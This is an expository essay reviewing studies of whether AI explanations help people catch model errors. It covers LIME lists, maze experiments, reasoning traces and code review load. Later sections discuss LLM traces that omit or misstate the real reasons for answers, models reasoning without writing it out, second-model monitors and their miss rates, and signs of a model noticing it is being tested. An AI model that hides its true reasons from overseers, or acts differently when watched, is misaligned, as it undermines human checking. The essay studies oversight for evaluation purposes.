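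This habit is a problem for the manager because her goal is different. She is looking for bad reasons, which often lead to correct predictions. In the newsgroups data, the explanation that exposed the header word "Posting" was for a correct prediction. If a real emergency email mentions Priya, the manager will agree that it is urgent and may move on before she notices the name.

One proposed remedy is to make explanations interactive, but people don't always use the controls they are given. Afroogh and colleagues cite a review of 34 systems which found that people make most sense of an AI when they can explore and adapt it, and that few systems allow this. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave people sliders for changing what a model had detected in an image, so that they could see whether its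 advice changed. Only 23 of the 52 lay people who had sliders while playing blackjack ever moved one, compared with 7 of 12 skin specialists diagnosing photographs. Similarly, a manager who is given a demonstration that lets her replace Priya's name may not try it unless somebody asks her to.

### When checking is worth the effort

People who accept an AI's wrong answer may be biased towards the first answer they see, or may trust the AI too much. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that they are also making a choice, though not always a conscious one. A person can accept the AI's answer, check it using the explanation, or work out the answer alone. Accepting takes no effort, but it lets through mistakes that the other two options would catch with some work.

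On this account, people use an explanation to check an AI's answer when doing so takes much less effort than the task itself and catching a mistake is worth that effort. If reading the explanation takes about as long as doing the task, it gives them no new reason to check. For example, guessing the calories in a photographed meal takes about as much work as checking an AI's list of guesses for each ingredient. Vasconcelos and colleagues think most earlier experiments used tasks like this, which would explain why explanations so rarely reduced overreliance in them.

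Five experiments with 731 people tested the account. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI. The AI was right about 80% of the time, close to the accuracy of people working alone. Its explanation was a path to the exit it chose, and when it was wrong, the path went through a wall. The mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side.

| What the researchers compared | How often people accepted wrong answers |
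|---|---|
| Highlighted path or no explanation, small and medium mazes | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path or no explanation, large mazes | Less often with the path |
| Highlighted path or written directions, medium and large mazes | Less often with the highlighted path |
| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent per correct answer, large mazes | Less often with 50 cents |
| Path that turned blue after crossing a wall, large mazes | Never, among 15 people |

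The written directions ("left, left, up") contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people given them accepted wrong answers about as often as people given no explanation. Following fifty such steps is hardly easier than solving the maze.

The bonus result also makes sense, because few people would search a large maze for a quarter of a cent. The AI in that experiment was wrong about one time in four, so someone who caught every mistake would gain about that much per maze at the low bonus and 12 cents at the high one.

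In the last experiment, 76 people chose between solving mazes with only the AI's answer for a larger reward and solving them with an explanation as well for a smaller one. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for the explanation in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. Both differences are in the direction the account predicts.

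This is the clearest evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance without anything else pushing people to think. But mazes suit explanations unusually well. The researchers drew every path themselves, so a mistake always showed as a line through a wall. A LIME list doesn't mark a wrong prediction as plainly. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that highlighted words or image patches give less complete information than a path, and they leave open whether their results extend to such explanations.

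### Explanations that settle the question

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that when an AI advises a person on a single decision, its explanations help the two do better together than either does alone only to the extent that the person can use them to verify the answer.

A maze is hard to solve, but a drawn path through it is easy to check. Similarly, if an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a reliable source that states this, the reader can accept the answer at once. A highlighted phrase in a film review isn't enough to confirm that the review is positive. Fok and Weld give the example of a review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. If an AI labels this review positive and highlights the praise, a reader who checks only the highlights will agree.

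If the AI gives a bad reason for a right answer, the reader may also wrongly reject the answer. A reader who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from the beginning, so the explanation saves no time.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 combinations of study and task by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where verification was possible, people with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. They did so in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also outperformed both, so the explanations may have added nothing.

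The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld relied on judgement to do the sorting, and they already knew how the experiments had turned out. New experiments would be a fairer test, and Fok and Weld suggest one in which people must say which of three exits has the shortest path from the start of a maze. Showing people the shortest paths to all three exits should help, but showing the path to only one shouldn't help much, because they can't tell from it whether another path is shorter.

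Fok and Weld exempt the manager's kind of decision from the argument. They think explanations may be better suited to auditing and debugging a model than to advising on single cases. An auditor hopes to find right answers with bad reasons, which are a nuisance to someone who just wants the answer. They also think that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer, as long as the reader can check that answer. The manager does need explanations that reflect how the classifier reached its answers, because she is judging the classifier and not the email.

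The effort of checking still matters to her. She can check "Priya" against what she knows in a second or two. A doctor who sees an unfamiliar image measurement at the top of a list would have to investigate it, and may decide not to. This suggests that readers will give explanations the most attention when they can judge the listed features quickly, although none of these experiments tested that for people judging a whole model.

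### Longer explanations and new terms

A longer explanation takes more effort to check, and Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured how much more. They showed people a meal or medicine recommended for an alien and a set of if-then rules, and asked whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Because the recommendations were for aliens, nobody could rely on knowledge of human food or drugs. They recruited 600 people and dropped those who failed the practice questions.

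The rules filled two, six or ten lines. Each extra line added 3.8 seconds to the response time for meals and 3.3 seconds for medicines, so people took about half a minute longer with ten lines than with two. They also liked the longer explanations less. Accuracy fell somewhat with length, though the drop was statistically reliable only for medicines.

The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, which is probably why the difficulty mainly slowed them down. A reader without that instruction can avoid the extra half minute by stopping early.

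Both length and newly defined terms slow people down. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) followed up this work with 900 recruits and two more tasks, predicting the recommendation and saying whether a change in the facts would alter the verdict on it. This time an extra line added only about one second, while each newly defined term added about six. In both studies, people were also 8 to 15 seconds faster when a rule spelled out a condition in full than when it used a name defined on another line, although the researchers had expected the names to help.

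A LIME explanation is a list of words, not a set of rules, so these times don't apply to it directly. But the manager's supplier might be tempted to replace the words with its own categories, such as "escalation language". The list would be shorter, but the manager would have to learn what each category meant and could no longer see Priya's name in it.

Extra information can also distract people, which is probably why people in the apartment-price experiments missed more of the model's large mistakes when they could see its workings. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found that seeing the workings didn't make people any better at following the model when that would have helped them.

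### Explanations as a sign of competence

People who don't read an explanation may still react to its presence. They may assume that an AI that can give reasons must have good ones. If so, a bad explanation would reassure them about as much as a good one.

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, varied the quality of the explanations while keeping the predictions the same. Their 1,058 participants guessed people's ages from photographs, most of them with help from a model's guess. Some also saw heatmaps of the pixels that had supposedly mattered to the model. The good heatmaps came from the model itself and mostly marked the eyes and lines on the face. Others came from a model that the researchers had trained on photographs whose backgrounds gave away the age, and these often marked the background. The rest were random and marked areas near the edge of the picture.

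| What people saw | Average error in years | How reasonable the explanations seemed, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 10.0 | |
| Model's guess only | 8.4 | |
| Guess and good heatmap | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Guess and heatmap from the flawed model | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| Guess and random heatmap | 8.7 | 4.7 |

The differences in error between the four groups that saw the model's guess could all be due to chance. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how far people's guesses were from the model's, and bad heatmaps didn't significantly increase that distance. A moderate effect remains possible, because the margin of error includes an increase of up to about a year and a half for random heatmaps. Still, people rated a picture of random blobs 4.7 out of 7 for being clear and reasonable, which suggests that many didn't examine it critically.

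Other participants noticed the problem with the heatmaps but carried on anyway. One wrote that the model did a poor job of recognising faces but that its age guesses sounded mostly right. The guesses came from a good model, so ignoring the heatmaps did this participant no harm, but someone auditing the model would have missed a serious warning by doing the same.

People with heatmaps didn't reliably stay closer to the model's guess than people without them, so the experiment doesn't show that the mere presence of an explanation creates trust. The results fit better with people judging the model by its guesses and paying little attention to the heatmaps.

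The study of student dropouts gives better evidence that an explanation's format can persuade people. When the AI disagreed with them, people's odds of switching to its answer were about 6.5 times as high with a written explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlights made no clear difference, although they conveyed the same kind of information. The estimates are very uncertain (for text, the plausible range is 2 to 22 times). The text and bar charts also came from the second round, which used a different AI with the same accuracy, so the format may not be the whole cause.

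A useful explanation would make people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and keep their own when it is wrong. The table shows how often they switched.

| Group | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 34% | 48% |
| Text, no experience with AI | 73% | 77% |
| Text, some experience with AI | 37% | 51% |
| Bar chart, some experience with AI | 59% | 53% |

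Written explanations made people without experience switch most of the time, whether or not they should have. The subgroups are small, and Spillner and colleagues call this part of their analysis purely descriptive, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But nothing in the table suggests that people in these subgroups used the explanations to tell good advice from bad much better than participants did overall. In the tweet-labelling experiment by Papenmeier and others, people similarly gave up correct answers more often when they saw faithful explanations.

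This kind of persuasion can look like help. If an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them agree with it will improve their results, as Fok and Weld point out. In the dropout study, participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% with the AI, close to the 73% the AI achieved alone. To find out whether explanations improve judgement, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the AI is wrong.

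Data scientists misread explanations too. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) reports observations of 11 data scientists and a survey of 197 more, who used two common tools for explaining models. One was SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features much as LIME does. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. So the manager can't assume that her supplier's engineers have read their explanations correctly.

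Explanations can also mislead by design, because somebody can build them to persuade people rather than to inform them.

### Making people think first

If people skim explanations because accepting an answer is so easy, a designer can make accepting it harder. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to do this, borrowing the idea from medicine, where checklists and enforced pauses interrupt snap diagnoses. In the first, people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

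The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and, for each meal, had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with one similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave figures for each, but it misidentified the main ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The table shows what people did about the ingredient in those cases.

| Display | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI's mistake | Made a different mistake |
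|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| One of the think-first versions | 27% | 48% | 26% |
| No AI | 49% | | |

Thinking first more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Across all meals, the think-first versions and the ordinary display gave almost identical results, so the gain on the AI's mistakes was either too small to improve the total or offset by losses elsewhere. Nobody saw the AI's suggestions without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed to the overreliance.

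Buçinca and colleagues have only limited evidence for their claim that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. People rated the think-first versions as significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted these versions slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. The remaining evidence is that people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, but this correlation might only mean that trusting people check less.

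The benefit of the think-first versions may also depend on the reader. Among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking, the share who got the whole replacement right despite the AI's mistake rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient.

Other experiments are less encouraging. In the age-guessing study, people who guessed before seeing the model's answer had an average final error of 8.5 years, about the same as people who saw the answer immediately. Everyone in the dropout study decided first, and they still skimmed the explanations. When the AI had the right answer and they had the wrong one, they kept their own about half the time. The longer they had spent on their choice, the less willing they were to change it, perhaps because they had become attached to it.

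The manager would gain little from first deciding whether an email is urgent, because she would mostly agree with the classifier and then skim the reasons. She could instead write down the two or three words that ought to matter before she opens the explanation. She would then notice "Priya" as a word she hadn't expected, even when the classifier got the email right. The experiments described here didn't test this, and it would take her longer. If each email took 40 seconds instead of 22, she would get through 15 in her ten minutes.

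## Whether the same limits hold for language models

Suppose the supplier offers to replace the manager's classifier with a language model, a program that writes text in response to a request. It would sort the email, draft replies and explain each decision in ordinary sentences, so the manager would no longer have to work out what "Priya +0.54" means. But she would still have only ten minutes to judge whether to trust the model, and she would learn less in that time than she would with the classifier.

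Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace can run to thousands of words. At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word trace takes eight minutes to read, so her budget B would shrink to one trace.

She would also learn less from her sample, because the model does more than one job. A sensible answer about a refund is weak evidence of what the model will do when someone asks it to delete an account. If customers make 200 kinds of request equally often, 27 random exchanges will cover about 25 kinds. If the model handles one kind badly, she has a 13% chance of seeing that kind in her sample.

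### Explanations the model writes itself

LIME finds "Priya" by deleting the name and recording how the output changes, but a language model's explanation is just more text it generates. The model could mark an email urgent because of Priya's name and then write that the customer sounds upset. That explanation would look fine to the manager, so to catch the problem she would have to change the name and run the model again.

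*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research showing that traces don't always reflect how a model reached its answer. It also notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be only a summary of the trace.

Summaries of a model's reasoning are easier to follow than the raw traces. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated how well they understood the reasoning, and raw traces averaged 3.46 while summaries averaged 4.55. Length is probably part of the reason. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that wordy traces burden human readers and hamper weaker models that oversee stronger ones.

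Language models don't write out all of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. Someone who read the whole reasoning trace of such a model could still miss the reason for its answer.

### Judging answers that people can't check

Palod and colleagues tested how explanations affect people who can't easily verify an answer. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and showed them maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the eight answers were right.

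The researchers put 25 people in each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either the full trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. The table shows percentages.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
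| Full trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

Palod and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answers, and no more wrong ones. They also judged answers as accurately as people who saw two-sided arguments.

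The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The group with no explanation had the highest rate, 47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% for the other groups, so this experiment doesn't show that explanations made people's trust less accurate. But the explanations helped very little, since even the best groups scored only 10 points above guessing.

The advantage of two-sided arguments is also uncertain. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements and has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the 7-point drop in accepted wrong answers could be due to chance. Two-sided arguments still seem worth testing on more people, because they give readers something specific to doubt.

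Before seeing each answer, people said how well they knew the problem. The next table shows the percentage of correct judgements at each level of knowledge.

| What people saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0 | 47.4 | 46.7 |
| Full trace | 63.6 | 61.7 | 58.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9 | 61.0 | 51.2 |
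| Arguments for and against | 61.5 | 64.0 | 56.7 |

People who already knew the answer did best with no explanation, perhaps because a long text gave them reasons to doubt themselves. This result probably rests on few judgements, since the researchers deliberately recruited people who would struggle with the problems. People who might have solved the problem with more time gained least from the summary, which is the format the large companies use.

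When the manager looks at a single email, her situation is usually the one in the first column. She needs to learn about the model from explanations, and this experiment didn't test whether she could.

People accepted the model's answer 87% of the time when they found its trace helpful, and 36% of the time when they didn't. But the reported figures imply that the model was wrong about 45% of the time when people found the trace helpful, and about 56% of the time when they didn't. People therefore treated a helpful trace as strong evidence that the answer was right, when it was only weak evidence.

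### Finding errors in the reasoning

A reader who can't check an answer might still notice faulty reasoning behind it. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 people. Each person saw one picture with a description of a moral situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning for that verdict. The researchers either left the reasoning sound or planted one error in it by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

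| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict, out of 7 | Trust in the model, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

These people had more warning than the manager would get, because the researchers asked them directly whether the reasoning contained an error. They still failed to notice about six in ten of the missing steps. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of those steps may have seemed too obvious to state.

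People who overlooked an error agreed with the verdict more than people who noticed one (4.08 against 3.30) and trusted the model more (3.12 against 1.99). This could be because people stop checking once they like the answer, or because finding an error gives them a good reason to agree less. Park and colleagues say that their results don't show that agreement reduces attention. Researchers could separate these explanations by recording people's own verdicts before showing them the model's.

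Confident wording also made people less likely to report an error. They reported one 40.5% of the time when the reasoning used phrases such as "without doubt", 47.0% with neutral wording and 50.4% with hedged wording. These averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the difference may be fewer false alarms. The wording made no clear difference to how much people said they trusted the model.

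The manager's problem is harder than any of these. The model could leave Priya's name out of its explanation and give a complete argument based on the customer's tone. A careful reader could then check the whole argument, find it valid, and still not know why the model marked the email urgent.

### Predicting the next answer

An explanation might help people predict what a model will do even if it isn't faithful. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. For example, the first question might be whether an animal makes a good pet, and the related one might add that the animal is a large wild tiger. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

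The human readers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. This gain could be due to chance or to taking a second look. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The paper concludes that explanations help people anticipate the model, but the clearest effect on these readers was that they felt more confident.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. For instance, GPT-4 had mentioned that the US school lunch programme serves eligible students, and one volunteer used this to predict that GPT-4 would say few students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations were less useful when the new question changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered.

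Explanations could also mislead people with persuasive details that didn't determine the model's answer. In the paper's example, one volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and took it to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. People sometimes abandoned a correct prediction because of such details.

Language models that took the same test gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. A researcher who used these models in place of people would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations help people.

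### When there is more output than people can review

Software teams already have more AI output than they can comfortably read. Developers usually submit each change to their code as a pull request, which a colleague is supposed to review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that told its engineers to use AI to double their pull requests. The data cover 196,212 pull requests over 28 months, during which the share labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

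The company reached its target after ten months, and each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did. When people reviewed a change, they increasingly approved it without comment.

An approval without comments doesn't prove that nobody read the change. The share of changes that developers later reversed also stayed flat, so reading less may have done the company little harm. But developers reverse a change only when they notice a problem, and a rare flaw could go unnoticed for a long time.

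Reviewers may also check work less carefully when a person's name is on it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that a person wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. Yet only 1.3% of the pull requests written by AI alone closed without any comment or review. Reviewers may assume that the human co-author has already checked the work.

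That assumption is getting less safe. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also reports that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code while reviewers write fewer comments per line.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people responsible for a piece of work instead of giving them more to read. An independent auditor would ask them to explain the work without AI help. If they couldn't, the work would stop until they could. Only a small sample of work would need to be audited, and the prospect of an audit might make people read more carefully. This is still a proposal, so nobody knows how well it would work. It also wouldn't reveal why a model reacts to Priya's name, because Bodkin and colleagues don't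 expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour.

### Letting another model read first

Another way to save the manager's time is to have a second model read all the explanations and pass on a summary or a few suspicious cases. Park and colleagues' results give an idea of how much time this could save. When they asked six models to find the errors they had planted for people, the models caught 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of missing steps.

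The instructions made a large difference. The checking model caught 31% of the missing steps when given a generic request to find errors, and 79% when given a list of error types to look for. In both cases it flagged 20% of the sound explanations. When told to look specifically for missing steps, it caught 90% but flagged half of the sound explanations.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 explanations have a missing step, and the second model uses the list of error types. It will flag about 40 of the 50, along with 190 sound explanations. If the manager then reads 27 of the flagged ones, she can expect to find about five real flaws, compared with one or two in a random sample of the same size. She could cover more cases with the same amount of reading by grouping similar ones and reading one from each group.

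But she won't see the ten flawed explanations that the second model missed. They are mixed in with 760 sound ones, and reading 27 of the 770 at random would give her only about a 30% chance of finding any of the flawed ones. The second model is also least reliable at catching missing steps, the errors she most needs help with because human readers find them hardest to catch.

A second model can also look at the first one's internal activity, which avoids relying on what the first model chooses to write. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe this activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. They train the pair to minimise the average reconstruction error

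$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

where h is the original activity (a long list of numbers), z is the description and R(z) is the rebuilt list. A description that preserves more of the information gets a better score, but nothing in the formula requires it to be true or even readable.

The descriptions have helped specialists find a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

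But the descriptions also contain invented details. When the text is about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes and check their conclusions by other methods. A manager who read one description and took it literally could easily form a false belief about the model.

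Choosing what to read remains a problem even here. In one experiment, the researchers looked for signs that Claude knew it was being tested, using descriptions from only 50 points in a response thousands of words long. They found fewer signs in these descriptions than in Claude's written text, apparently because the 50 points mostly missed the relevant passage.

Lindsey says that translating internal activity into text is proving workable, and that Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools. But Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A buyer should be at least as cautious, since she can't run the independent checks.

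She can test the second model, though. Her staff could mix 20 explanations with known flaws into the pile and count how many it catches. If it catches all 20, it probably catches at least 86% of flaws like those. The test doesn't measure how well it catches kinds of flaws that her staff didn't think to plant, and she would have to repeat it whenever the supplier changed either model.
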